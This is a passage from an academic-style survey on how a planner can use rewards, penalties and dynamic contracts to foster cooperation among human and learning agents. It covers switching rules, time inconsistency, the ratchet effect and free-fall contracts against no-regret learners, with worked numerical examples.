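Baumann and colleagues' planner learned that an incentive costs less when it targets the rarer action. When 1,000 people play the Prisoner's Dilemma, the cost of giving 1.1 to each cooperator can differ greatly from the cost of taking 1.1 from each defector.

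| Cooperators | Cost of rewards per round | Cost of penalties per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 1,089 |
| 500 | 550 | 550 |
| 990 | 1,089 | 11 |

The last column assumes that imposing a penalty costs the planner as much as the defector loses. Most of the research in this section makes a similar assumption, because penalties require inspectors and courts. Penalties would always be cheaper for a planner that kept the fines and paid nothing for enforcement.

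*First carrot, then stick* (Chen, Sasaki and colleagues, 2015) quotes an example from the sociologist Pamela Oliver. An arts fund that needs contributions from only 5% of the population can print the donors' names in a programme, whereas punishing the other 95% would be absurd.

Monitoring costs money even when nobody defects. If checking one person costs 0.1, checking all 1,000 costs 100 per round. Checking a random tenth costs only 10, but the penalty must then be 11 to have the same average effect. Rewards may need less monitoring, because cooperators, unlike defectors, have a reason to reveal what they did.

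A reward transfers money to its recipient, while a penalty can leave everyone poorer. The 2025 review *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons* reports mixed evidence on which of the two raises cooperation more, but reports that rewards lead to higher group payoffs.

Rewards are wasteful in their own way because some go to agents who would have cooperated anyway. In Chicken, a subsidy of 0.5 gets everyone to cooperate, but two thirds would have done so without it, so each additional cooperator costs the planner 1.5 per round.

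### Switching from rewards to penalties

Chen and colleagues asked how a planner with a fixed budget should divide it between rewards and penalties. They used the public goods game, in which each of $n$ people can put an amount $c$ into a pool. The pool grows by a factor $r$ and everyone in the group gets an equal share. A contributor gets back only $rc/n$ of its own money, so defecting earns more by

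$$D = c\,(1-r/n).$$

With groups of five, a contribution of 1 and a pool that doubles, $D$ is 0.6.

The planner has a budget of $u$ per group member, or $nu$ in total. If it spends everything on rewards, the cooperators in the group share the money equally. If it spends everything on penalties, the defectors share the loss. When a fraction $x$ of a large population cooperates, each unit of $u$ improves the relative payoff of cooperating by

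$$h_R(x)=\frac{1-(1-x)^n}{x}\quad\text{(rewards)},\qquad h_P(x)=\frac{1-x^n}{1-x}\quad\text{(penalties)}.$$

In groups of five, $h_R$ falls from 5 to 1 as cooperation spreads, because a lone cooperator receives the group's whole budget, while five cooperators share it. For penalties, $h_P$ rises from 1 to 5.

The effect of mixing rewards and penalties is a weighted average of their separate effects, so the planner should always spend the whole budget on whichever is stronger at that moment. If rewards and penalties are equally effective per unit spent, the planner should reward until half the population cooperates and then punish. This threshold does not depend on the budget, the group size or the growth of the pool. If a penalty is 1.5 times as effective as a reward of the same cost, the planner should switch earlier, when about 38% of the population cooperates in the case of groups of five.

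The planner needs a budget of 0.6 per person to get everyone to cooperate with rewards alone, or to get cooperation started with penalties alone. The switching rule needs only 0.31, because even at its weakest point, when half the population cooperates, each unit of budget is worth 1.94. With a budget between 0.12 and 0.31, the switching rule gets cooperation started, but it stalls before reaching half the population.

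Chen and colleagues also placed 10,000 simulated players on a grid, where each played with its four nearest neighbours. The planner chose a reward or a penalty separately for each neighbourhood, based on conditions there. Starting from a single cooperator, a budget of 0.22 per person converted the whole grid to cooperation. Rewards alone with the same budget left small clusters of cooperators among defectors. Switching between rewards and penalties according to local figures worked better than switching according to the population average, although in practice a planner would have to pay for the local figures.

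The saving is largest after cooperation is established. When one defector appears in a cooperating population, restoring full cooperation costs 1,000 to 100,000 times as much with rewards as with penalties or the switching rule, because the planner has to reward everyone but only has to punish where someone defects.

In this model, an outside institution pays for the incentives. Chen and colleagues also considered charging every player an equal share of the budget, but this did not change behaviour because cooperators and defectors pay the same amount. They note that people in experiments also tend to move from rewards to penalties, but do so as contributions fall, whereas in the model the switch should come as contributions rise.

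### The cheapest path to cooperation

The switching rule leaves the size of the budget fixed. Wang, Chen and Szolnoki (2019), in *Exploring optimal institutional incentives for public cooperation*, instead let the budget vary over time, but study rewards and penalties separately. Under replicator dynamics, the share of cooperators changes at the rate

$$\dot x = x(1-x)\,\big[u\,h(x)-D\big],$$

where $h$ is $h_R$ or $h_P$. The planner chooses $u$ at every moment to bring cooperation from $x_0$ to a target such as 99%. It has no deadline, and minimises the total

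$$J=\int_0^{t_f}\frac{(nu)^2}{2}\,dt ,$$

where $t_f$ is the time at which it reaches the target.

Let $V(x)$ be the lowest possible cost of reaching the target from $x$. Along the cheapest path, whatever the planner spends in the next instant must reduce the remaining cost by the same amount. No other choice of $u$ can do better, so

$$0=\min_u\Big\{\frac{(nu)^2}{2}+V'(x)\,x(1-x)\big[u\,h(x)-D\big]\Big\}.$$

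This is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, the standard condition for an optimal path. Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives $n^2u=-V'(x)\,x(1-x)\,h(x)$. Substituting this back into the equation leaves

$$u^*h(x)=2D .$$

The planner should therefore always offer twice the incentive that makes cooperating and defecting earn the same. Cooperation then grows at the rate $Dx(1-x)$, as fast as it would shrink with no incentive. The reward budget has to rise as cooperation spreads, while the penalty budget falls.

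Wang and colleagues worked through an example with groups of five and a pool that triples, so $D$ is 0.4. Going from 50% to 99% cooperation costs 68.6 with the optimal reward and 7.8 with the optimal penalty. They compared these with other plans, including a constant budget of 0.5, and the optimal plans were cheaper. But 0.5 is a poor choice of constant. The same equations give these costs for the best constant budgets, which are about 0.73 for rewards and 0.29 for penalties:

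| From 50% to 99% cooperation | Rewards | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal varying budget | 68.6 | 7.8 |
| Best constant budget | 69.8 | 8.6 |
| Constant budget of 0.5 | 89 | 10.7 |

A well-chosen constant incentive costs only 2% more than the optimal plan for rewards and 10% more for penalties. Choosing that constant requires knowing $D$, as does the optimal plan.

In an example that starts with 1% cooperators, switching from rewards to penalties partway saves far more than continuously adjusting the size of either. Using only rewards or only penalties costs 76.4, even when the planner varies them optimally. Using rewards until half the agents cooperate, and penalties after that, costs 7.8 for each stage, or 15.6 in total.

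These totals cover only the cost of reaching 99% cooperation. They exclude the cost of maintaining it, which is high with rewards and low with penalties.

### Why the squared cost matters

The factor of two comes from squaring the budget in $J$. Squaring makes sense if large budgets are disproportionately hard to raise, but it means the costs above are not amounts of money.

Suppose the cost is proportional to $u^m$ instead. While cooperation moves from $x$ to $x+dx$, the planner pays that cost for a time proportional to $1/(u\,h-D)$, so it should minimise $u^m/(u\,h-D)$. The answer is

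$$u^*h(x)=\frac{m}{m-1}\,D .$$

The best incentive is twice the break-even incentive for $m=2$ and 1.5 times for $m=3$. It grows without limit as $m$ approaches 1, where the cost is just the money spent. The planner should then pay as much as it can for as short a time as possible, because part of every payment only offsets the advantage of defecting, and a faster change means offsetting it for less time.

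The optimal reward in the example costs about 39 per group. Raising the incentive from twice to eleven times the break-even level would reduce this to about 22, and no reward could bring it below 19.6. But this assumes that people change their behaviour ten times as fast when the net gain from doing so is ten times as large, and if they can't, the extra money has little effect.

### Networks and misjudged payoffs

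In some settings the best incentive stays the same as the level of cooperation changes. *Optimization of institutional incentives for cooperation in structured populations* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies a network in which each person has $k$ neighbours. A cooperator pays $c$ to give a neighbour a benefit $b$, and the planner adds a reward or penalty to each interaction. When payoffs only slightly influence whom people copy, the break-even incentive is the same at every level of cooperation. The best incentive is twice that amount, so it is also constant, and it is the same for rewards and penalties.

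The size of the best incentive depends on how people copy each other. With four neighbours, a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, the best incentive is 2 if people compare themselves with one neighbour at a time. It is only 1 if a randomly chosen person's neighbours compete to replace that person's strategy, because clusters of cooperators then support each other. Simulations on irregular networks gave similar results.

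With a constant incentive, the planner doesn't have to track the level of cooperation, as Wang and colleagues point out, although it still has to see who cooperates in order to pay them. The choice between rewards and penalties still matters. The planner's cost here is the square of what it actually pays out, and raising cooperation from 50% to 99% costs about 18 times as much with rewards as with penalties. Rewards are cheaper only if the initial share of cooperators is smaller than the share of defectors the planner will accept at the end.

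Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency of cooperation incentives in evolutionary population games under payoff-observation errors*, show that the cost of intervention can also change when people misjudge how well others are doing. If everyone overestimates other people's payoffs by 50%, the population responds 25% faster to the difference between cooperating and defecting. The optimal incentive is still $2c$, but the planner needs it for less time, so its total cost falls by 20%. If everyone underestimates other people's payoffs by 50%, the cost rises by a third.

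When cooperators and defectors misjudge each other's payoffs by different amounts, the optimal incentive changes with the level of cooperation. Suppose cooperators underestimate defectors' payoffs by 50%, while defectors underestimate cooperators' by 10%. With a benefit of 2, a cost of 1 and an equal mix of rewards and penalties, the incentive should fall from about 2.2 to 1.3 as cooperation spreads. A planner would have to know the size of both errors to calculate this.

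### When chance can undo cooperation

In an infinite population, cooperation that has reached 99% stays there while the incentive lasts. But in a small population, a few people who try defecting can start a collapse by chance, and the planner has to intervene again.

Han and Tran-Thanh (2018), in *Cost-effective external interference for promoting the evolution of cooperation*, studied this problem in a population of $N$ people. Now and then one person considers copying another and does so with probability

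$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}},$$

where $\Delta$ is how much more the other person earns and $\beta$ measures how strongly people copy success. With a payoff difference of 1, the probability is 52.5% if $\beta$ is 0.1 and almost 100% if $\beta$ is 10.

An outside planner pays $\theta$ to every cooperator, but only while there are at most $t$ of them. New behaviours appear so rarely that the population is nearly always uniform. For cooperation to prevail at least a fraction $\omega$ of the time in the long run, the planner needs

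$$t\,\theta \;\ge\; \frac1\beta\ln\frac{\omega}{1-\omega}+\frac{N(g+f)}{2}+R-P ,$$

where $g$ and $f$ are greed and fear, and $R-P$ is the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. In their Prisoner's Dilemma all three are 1. With 100 people and $\beta=0.1$, the right-hand side for 99% cooperation is about 147. A payment of 5 is therefore enough if the planner continues until there are 30 cooperators, and a payment of 40 is enough if it stops at 4. A payment of 1 cannot work, since it would need 147 cooperators.

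The planner can stop at 4 cooperators because it raises their number again whenever it falls back to 4. Once the planner stops, cooperators are at a disadvantage and have to spread by luck, but the repeated interventions give them many more attempts at taking over than defectors get.

The smallest workable threshold for ending payments is not always the cheapest. If the planner stops too early, defection returns and the money is wasted. If it stops very late, it pays cooperators who would have survived without help. In Han and Tran-Thanh's simulations with $\beta=0.1$, cooperators could maintain themselves once they made up about 90% of the population, and an intermediate threshold had the lowest expected cost. With $\beta=1$, the planner did best to pay at every level of cooperation, because defectors' advantage then reliably reverses any gains.

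### Why a larger incentive can cost less

Duong and Han (2021), in *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives in finite populations*, calculated the expected cost when an outside institution pays $\theta$ to reward each cooperator or punish each defector, however many cooperators there are. In the games they studied, defecting has the same advantage at every level of cooperation, so the break-even incentive equals that advantage.

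If people copy success very reliably, the expected cost of rewards in a population of $N = 100$ is about $2.6N^2\theta$ just below the break-even incentive, $5.2N^2\theta$ exactly at it and $3.1N^2\theta$ just above it. At break-even neither behaviour has an advantage, so the population drifts between them for a long time while the planner keeps paying. A slightly larger incentive favours cooperation and ends this drift, which lowers the expected cost.

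In an example with three people and $\beta=10$, the smallest reward that gives 70% cooperation is 1.94, at an expected total cost of 26.4. Raising the reward to about 2.16 lowers the cost to 25.6 and increases cooperation to 99%.

This happens only when people copy success strongly enough. With a benefit of 1.8 and a cost of 1, $\beta$ has to exceed 5.75 in a population of three and 3.04 in a population of 50. Below those values, the total cost rises with the incentive, so the planner should offer the smallest one that meets its target.

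Duong and Han also proved that rewards cost less than penalties below the break-even incentive and more above it. Achieving more than 50% cooperation requires an incentive above break-even, so penalties are always cheaper for that goal, assuming both cost the same per unit of effect. But for 100 people who reliably copy success, the saving is only about 16%, far less than in the infinite-population models. The calculation counts payments only while cooperators and defectors are both present, so it leaves out the cost of rewarding everyone once all cooperate, when rewards are most expensive.

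*Cost optimisation of hybrid institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations* (Duong, Durbac and Han, 2023) proposes that a planner who knows the number of cooperators can spend less by rewarding cooperators when they are the minority and penalising defectors when they are. Cooperation is just as frequent, because a reward and a penalty of the same size have the same effect on which behaviour people copy. In a population of 100 where people copy almost at random, this combination costs about 27% as much as either incentive alone.

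Duong, Durbac and Han (2024) proved in *Cost optimisation of individual-based institutional reward incentives for promoting cooperation* that if the planner pays only when there is exactly one cooperator, raising the payment never lowers the expected cost.

The cost of rewards also depends on the game. Duong, Durbac and Han (2025), in *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games*, simulated populations of ten in games where the advantage of defecting changes with the number of cooperators. When players strongly tended to copy success, the cost in the Prisoner's Dilemma rose, fell and then rose again as the incentive grew. In a version of Chicken, it only rose. In the Stag Hunt, it peaked, dropped sharply and levelled off, because cooperators need little help once they are the majority.

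The same work covers collective-risk games, which model problems such as climate change. In one example, groups of five need at least two members to give up a tenth of their money, or everyone may lose what they have left. The cost of intervening rose and fell more sharply when the risk of that loss was higher.

Low spending can also be a sign of failure. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with ten people who copy success very reliably, rewards that are too small to work cost about $11\theta$ because hardly anyone qualifies for them, whereas effective ones cost $100\theta$.

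### When cooperation is not worth its price

The cheapest way to reach a given level of cooperation may still leave people worse off than no intervention would. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) measures social welfare as everyone's total payoff minus the institution's spending.

Suppose a cooperator pays $c$ to create a benefit $b$ for someone else, and only a fraction $a$ of each reward reaches its recipient, with administration using up the rest. A cooperator who receives a reward then adds

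$$b-c-(1-a)\,\theta$$

to welfare. In a large population, the reward has to be at least $c/a$ to make cooperation pay, which leaves $b-c/a$. With a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, each cooperator adds 0.75 if 80% of the money gets through. If only 40% does, each cooperator lowers welfare by 0.5, and the planner should not pay for cooperation at all.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that the reward that maximizes welfare is either zero or close to the break-even level, and that the gap from break-even in the second case shrinks as people copy success more strongly. This reward can differ considerably from the cheapest one that meets a target for cooperation. If the target requires a larger reward than the one that maximizes welfare, the planner must give up some welfare to reach it.

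The welfare calculation weakens this result because, like the cost calculations, it counts only the rounds in which both behaviours are present. Those periods last longest near the break-even incentive, so total welfare is high there partly because more rounds are counted. The calculation also leaves out the long periods when everyone cooperates, which a larger incentive would make more common.

The same choice makes penalties look worse. A penalty counts twice in welfare, as a cost to the planner and as a loss to the defector, and Nguyen and colleagues find that the best penalty is often zero. They had to set the benefit of cooperation at 25 times its cost to show a case where some penalty was better than none. When rewards and penalties are equally efficient, rewards give higher welfare in a population of 100 for any budget, as long as at least 9% of the money reaches its recipients. But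 penalties reduce welfare only while defectors remain, and most of the benefit comes afterwards, when everyone cooperates and the planner has nobody to punish. Counting those later rounds would make penalties look considerably better.

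## When agents anticipate the planner, and when the planner exploits them

A planner free to vary its rule seems certain to do at least as well as one restricted to fixed schemes, by an argument in three steps:

1. A fixed scheme is a dynamic scheme whose rule never changes.
2. A planner who may change the rule can therefore choose any fixed scheme, and many other schemes as well.
3. A larger set of choices never makes the best choice worse.

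The argument holds for a planner who can commit at the start to a whole plan, including its response to every later event, because one such plan is to never change anything. A planner who cannot commit can still announce a fixed scheme, but agents know that it will reconsider later, so they respond to what they expect it to do then. The planner can no longer choose a fixed scheme that agents believe in, so the second step fails.

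Economists had this debate about central banks. *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy* recounts that the case for binding rules was weak until 1977, because a bank with full discretion could apparently adopt any policy that a rule could require. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed why this reasoning fails.

### Plans that the planner will not want to keep

One of their examples is a flood plain where a government would prefer that nobody built houses. If people build there anyway, the government's best response is to put up dams and levees. People foresee that the government will protect them, so they build.

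Suppose a house on the plain is worth 2 to its owner, flooding would cost the owner 5, and protection costs the government 3 per house. Once the house exists, spending 3 to prevent a loss of 5 is the right decision. But building the house and then protecting it produces a net loss of 1. The government could avoid this loss if it could commit to never protecting the plain, because owners would then expect to lose 3 by building and would not build.

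To state the problem generally, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the planner's policies in two periods, $b_1$ and $b_2$ the agents' behaviour, and $S$ the result for society. A planner who chooses $p_2$ when the second period arrives treats $b_1$ as past and sets

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial p_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial b_2}\frac{\partial b_2}{\partial p_2}=0 .$$

But agents chose $b_1$ partly on the basis of the $p_2$ they expected. A planner who commits in advance takes this into account, which adds a term:

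$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial p_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial b_2}\frac{\partial b_2}{\partial p_2}+\frac{\partial b_1}{\partial p_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial b_1}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial b_2}\frac{\partial b_2}{\partial b_1}\right]=0 .$$

The two conditions agree only if the extra term is zero, for example because agents ignore the future. Otherwise the best plan is time-inconsistent, meaning the planner will want to abandon it partway through. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, society does best to let everyone use it, but few people would invest in inventing if they expected that.

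The planner in this argument is well informed and weighs every future effect of each decision. Its only weakness is that it decides too late to influence earlier behaviour. The problem does not require a conflict of interests. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that it arises even when all households are identical.

Kydland and Prescott also considered policymakers who estimate how people behave, choose the best policy for that behaviour, and estimate again when it changes. In most of their examples, this process settled on a policy worse than one the policymakers could have achieved by committing in advance. In some, it never settled, and attempts to stabilise the economy made it less stable. Canyakmaz and colleagues' planner works similarly, making a new plan at every step, but it avoids these problems because its agents react to current payments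 without anticipating later ones.

A fixed scheme also needs commitment, since k-implementation works only if agents believe the planner's promises. A law or signed contract that is hard to change can provide this commitment, which makes the scheme's rigidity an advantage.

### Holding back to keep the pay high

A planner who learns from behaviour gives agents a reason to hide what they would accept. In Soviet industry, a factory that beat its quota could expect a higher quota the next year, so managers avoided producing too much. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

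Suppose a planner values an agent's cooperation at 2 in each of two rounds. The agent loses either 0.5 or 1 each time it cooperates, and the planner thinks there is an 80% chance that the loss is 0.5. If the planner can commit, it does best to offer 0.5 in both rounds. It then has an 80% chance of gaining 1.5 in each round, for an expected total of 2.4. Offering 1 in both rounds would guarantee cooperation but gain the planner only 2 in total.

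If the planner cannot commit to its offers in advance, it will use whatever it learns in the first round. If the agent refuses 0.5, the planner will take this as a sign that the loss is 1 and will want to raise its offer. An agent that loses only 0.5 therefore has a reason to refuse. It gives up nothing in the first round, where the payment would only have covered its loss, and it may gain 0.5 in the second. The planner can no longer rely on a low first offer, so it does best to offer 1 in the first round and 0.5 in the second, for an expected total of 2.2, which is 0.2 less than it could get with commitment.

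Any planner that learns agents' payoffs by paying them faces this danger if the agents know how it will use what it learns. More rounds make the danger worse, because an agent that reveals a small loss is paid less in every later round.

### Defecting to attract payments

Commitment does not protect a planner who commits to a bad rule. Suppose the planner in a Prisoner's Dilemma commits to a bonus for cooperating that starts at 1.1 and rises by 0.1 each time the player defects. The starting bonus makes the payoff from cooperating 0.1 higher than the payoff from defecting, so a player who responds only to current payoffs always cooperates, and the bonus never rises.

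A player who looks ahead over $T$ rounds can do better by defecting $k$ times at the start. Each defection costs it 0.1, and afterwards it collects an extra $0.1k$ in each of the remaining $T-k$ rounds. Its gain over constant cooperation is

$$0.1\,k\,(T-k)-0.1\,k = 0.1\,k\,(T-k-1).$$

Over 100 rounds, the player's best choice is to defect in the first 50 (or 49), for a gain of 245. The planner then pays that player 6.1 per round for 50 rounds, or 305 in total. A fixed bonus of 1.1 would have cost 110 and produced twice as much cooperation.

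Announcing the rule in advance solves the flood plain problem but doesn't help here, because it only makes it easier for agents to calculate the best number of defections. The planner needs a rule that does not reward an agent for its own past defection.

One option is to tie the bonus to the behaviour of a large group. Suppose everyone's bonus rises by 0.1 times the share of the group that defected. With 1,000 agents, a single agent that defects in the first round still loses 0.1 but raises its bonus by only 0.0001 in each of the 99 later rounds, or about 0.01 in all. Defecting alone to raise the bonus is profitable only in groups of fewer than 99. Agents in a larger group could still profit by defecting together, as members of a cartel or a trade association might.

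Alternatively, the planner can use a timetable, which no agent can influence. Agents may still respond by waiting. Kydland and Prescott note that the effect of an investment tax credit depends on the credit firms expect later. A firm that expects a larger credit next year has a reason to postpone investing. A subsidy that falls over time encourages early action.

An end date also limits what agents can gain by defecting. With the rising bonus, the most a player can gain is 245 over 100 rounds but only 2 over ten. But the date has to be credible. If cooperation is about to collapse when the subsidy ends, the planner will be tempted to extend it, and agents who expect an extension can defect near the deadline to bring one about.

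### Paying first and stopping later

Agents that learn only from past payoffs do not set such traps, but a planner can trap them. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) studies a planner who hires an agent for $T$ rounds. In the paper's example, each success is worth 1 to the planner. The planner cannot see how hard the agent works, so it pays the agent a share $\alpha$ of each success.

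| Effort | Cost to the agent | Chance of success | Lowest share that produces it | Planner's profit at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Full | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

No fixed contract earns the planner more than 1/3 per round. The planner can earn more by paying slightly more than 2/3 for the first half of the time and nothing after that. In the first half, the agent works at full effort and the planner earns 1/3 per round. In the second half, the agent continues at half effort without pay and the planner earns 1/2 per round. The average is 5/12, a quarter more than under the best fixed contract.

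The agent works unpaid because it is a mean-based learner, which means it almost always picks the action that would have earned the most so far. Formally, let $\sigma_a(t)$ be the total payoff that action $a$ would have earned up to round $t$. Whenever $\sigma_a(t)$ trails another action's total by more than $\gamma T$, the learner takes action $a$ with probability at most $\gamma$, where $\gamma$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. Multiplicative weights and several other standard methods have this property.

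With 1,000 rounds, the totals are:

| Effort | After 500 paid rounds | After 250 unpaid rounds | After 500 unpaid rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 83 | 42 | 0 |
| Full | 83 | −42 | −167 |

When the pay stops, full effort loses 1/2 per round and immediately drops behind. Half effort loses only 1/6 per round, and its earlier earnings keep it ahead of idleness until the last round. The agent ends with nothing because its losses from unpaid work in the second half cancel its earnings from the first.

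Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract, because the agent falls through its actions from the most costly to the least costly. They prove that when the planner pays a share of the proceeds, some free-fall contract always earns the planner at least as much as any other dynamic contract. Tapering the pay has no advantage, because the planner can move any payment made during the fall to an earlier time, when it keeps the agent working harder. The result does not hold for every kind of contract. In one case with four actions and four outcomes, a more complicated contract earned at least 0.764 per round, while the best free-fall contract earned at most 0.753.

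Sellers can use a similar trick in repeated auctions. In *Mean-based algorithms* (2026), the seller starts with low prices, which lead a learning bidder to bid aggressively, and then raises the price. According to *No Coin Left Behind* (2026), the seller's revenue can approach the entire gain from trade.

### Learners that resist

The free-fall contract works on an agent with no regret, meaning that no single action repeated throughout would have earned it more. Over the 1,000 rounds the agent earns about zero. Idling or giving half effort in every round would have earned the same, and giving full effort in every round would have lost 167.

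Swap regret, the stricter test introduced earlier, exposes the mistake because it allows a different replacement for each action the learner used. If $a_t$ is the action it took in round $t$, $v_t(a)$ is what action $a$ would have earned in that round, and $\rho$ assigns a replacement to each action, then

$$\mathrm{SwapReg}(T)=\max_{\rho}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[v_t\big(\rho(a_t)\big)-v_t(a_t)\Big].$$

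All the half-effort rounds were unpaid, so the agent would have saved 83 by idling in them instead. A no-swap-regret learner, whose swap regret per round goes to zero, would not have made this mistake.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that in the long run a planner facing such a learner can do no better than its best fixed commitment. The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. Within each group, that action must be close to the best response to the planner's average behaviour, or the learner would have swap regret. In the contract example, the planner must therefore pay an average share of at least 1/3 over the half-effort rounds and at least 2/3 over the full-effort rounds. In either case it earns at most 1/3 per round on average, however it times the payments.

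Deng and colleagues also show that a learner with only two actions gets this protection from ordinary no-regret learning. In hindsight, it could have changed all its choices to the first action, changed them all to the second, or exchanged the two actions throughout. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from the other two changes, so it can be large only if one of those is.

This matters for social dilemmas, where the choice is often only between cooperating and defecting. In the earlier example, an agent preferred action A to B by 0.4. Paying it 1 per round for B over 100 rounds let the planner get another 300 rounds of B for only 0.2 each. The planner spent 160 over the 400 rounds, or 0.4 per round, the same as a constant payment of 0.4 would have cost.

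A learner with more than two actions is protected from the planner only if it has low swap regret. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that for any learner without it, there is some game in which a planner gains substantially more than from its best fixed commitment, although the planner may need many actions. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* points out that even when the learner has low swap regret, the planner's advantage may take a very long time to disappear, and that games with private information or several moves per round require stronger conditions.

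### When both sides gain

In the three-action example, the agent earns nothing from the free-fall contract, as it would from a fixed share of 1/3. A fixed share of 2/3 would have given it 1/6 per round at no cost to the planner. But a free-fall contract can also leave the agent better off than the best fixed contract does. Suppose an agent can be idle or choose one of three levels of effort, with these values per round:

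| Effort | Value of the work | Cost to the agent | Lowest share that produces it | Planner's profit at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 | 2 | 1/6 | 10 |
| Medium | 36 | 20 | 3/4 | 9 |
| High | 76 | 56 | 9/10 | 7.6 |

High effort creates the most value after costs, 20 per round, but the planner would have to give the agent nine tenths of the proceeds to induce it. The planner's best fixed contract therefore pays the agent one sixth of the proceeds. This produces low effort, earning the planner 10 and the agent nothing after costs.

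The best free-fall contract pays nine tenths for five sixths of the time and then stops. During the paid period, the planner earns 7.6 per round and the agent 12.4. In the last sixth, the agent works at medium effort for nothing, so the planner earns 36 per round and the agent loses 20. Over the whole period, the planner averages about 12.3 and the agent 7, so both do better than under the best fixed contract. The unpaid work at the end makes the generous pay at the start worthwhile for the planner.

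A more sophisticated agent, one with no swap regret, would do worse here. The planner would gain nothing from the generous period, so it would offer one sixth throughout and the agent would earn nothing. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that such cases persist when the payoffs change slightly. With $n$ actions, the total gain can be of order $n$ times larger than under the best fixed contract, and the agent's share of order $\log n$ times larger. They contrast this with auctions, where a mean-based buyer can end up with nothing.

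### An uncertain end date

The planner has to know when the relationship will end. In the three-action example, its lead over the best fixed contract comes entirely from the unpaid rounds. These are its average profits per round if it plans for 1,000 rounds but the relationship ends earlier or later:

| Actual end | 500 | 750 | 1,000 | 1,250 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average profit | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

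If the relationship ends at round 500, the planner has gained nothing over the fixed contract. If it lasts beyond round 1,000, the agent stops working and the average falls. The planner could prevent this by paying one third from then on, but that would only preserve its lead of 83, which adds less to the average as the rounds accumulate. To increase the lead, it would first have to rebuild the agent's earnings from effort.

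Guruganesh and colleagues prove that a lasting advantage is impossible. Suppose the planner knows only that the end will come between round $T$ and round $\gamma T$, and wants to beat the best fixed contract by a fraction $\varepsilon$ whenever it comes. For the three-action example, their bound rules this out once

$$\gamma>e^{1/(2\varepsilon)} .$$

A guaranteed advantage of 10% is therefore impossible if the latest end date is more than about 148 times the earliest. The bound is loose, so a 10% advantage may become impossible at a much smaller ratio. But if a dynamic contract beats the best fixed one when the end date is known, some small advantage remains for any finite range of dates.

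A credible end date therefore limits what forward-looking agents can gain by defecting, while knowing the end date helps the planner exploit agents that look only backwards.

### From one agent to a group

The results on free-fall contracts concern a single agent, and Guruganesh and colleagues leave teams of learners as an open question. Deng and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, a planner facing one no-regret learner can always get close to what its best fixed commitment would earn. *Playing against no-regret players* (D'Andrea, 2022) shows that this guarantee can fail when the planner faces two such learners.

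In one of D'Andrea's games, two learners each earn 1 if they both choose option A or both choose option B. The planner earns 1 if they choose B and nothing if they choose A, and cannot influence them. If they start at A, they have no regret and stay there, so the planner gets 0, although the equilibrium at B would give it 1. The Stag Hunt has the same problem. The planner can also do worse than in any Nash equilibrium. In a second game, the learners cycle through three outcomes and the planner averages −1/3, while the worst Nash equilibrium would give it 0.

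D'Andrea proves a weaker guarantee. If the learners have no internal regret, a close relative of swap regret, the planner can secure what its best commitment would earn in the worst correlated equilibrium that could follow. This planner can act only through its own moves in the game. The results on steering show that a planner that can also pay the learners is in a stronger position.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues' upper bound on what a planner can earn extends the limit on exploitation to groups whose members all have low swap regret. If each agent can only cooperate or defect, low ordinary regret is enough. In many real dilemmas, agents have more choices, such as how many hours to work or how much to contribute. A planner in these settings might get some unpaid cooperation from mean-based learners by rewarding large contributions and then stopping the rewards, but nobody has worked out how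 much, or whether the agents' effects on one another would end that cooperation sooner.

### Agents that can leave

An agent that does badly under a planner may be able to quit. This option protects forward-looking agents from a free-fall contract, since they would leave when the pay stopped, but it doesn't protect a mean-based learner that judges quitting by its past record. In the three-action example, idling already gives the agent a payoff of zero, as quitting would, and the agent still prefers unpaid work until the end.

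Honest planners also have to keep people from leaving. *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* requires every agent to end up at least as well off as in the original equilibrium, and the planner can only move money between agents. The planner first compensates each agent for any loss and then divides what remains. In a two-agent example, the original equilibrium gives the agents 0 and −16. The best joint behaviour gives them 12 and −20, which raises the total by 8 but leaves the second agent 4 worse off. If the first agent pays 8 to the second, they end up with 4 and −12, a gain of 4 each.

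Such compensation is possible only if the total payoff rises. A planner that gives one agent's payoff much more weight than the others' may choose a target that uses up the whole surplus, so that after compensation nobody is better off, not even the agent it meant to favour.

The guarantee covers only the final state, so an agent may still lose during the transition and leave before the benefits arrive. Earlier work by two of the same researchers made every agent's payoff rise throughout, but did not ensure that agents ended up better off than in the original equilibrium.

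Starting with a bonus instead of a fine can make the transition easier to accept. Suppose 25% of a population cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and anyone can leave and earn 1, the payoff from mutual defection. With a fine of 1.1 for defecting, cooperators earn 0.75 and defectors 0.65, so everyone has an immediate reason to leave, although those who stayed would eventually earn about 3. Under replicator dynamics, cooperators' earnings take about 4 units of time to reach 1. A bonus of 1.1 for cooperating changes behaviour just as fast, and everyone earns at least 1.75 from the start. Once about 37% cooperate, the planner can replace the bonus with the fine without reducing anyone's earnings below 1. Chen and colleagues recommend switching from rewards to penalties at one half on grounds of cost, and in this game that switch would also keep everyone from leaving.

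## Experiments with people and with language-model agents

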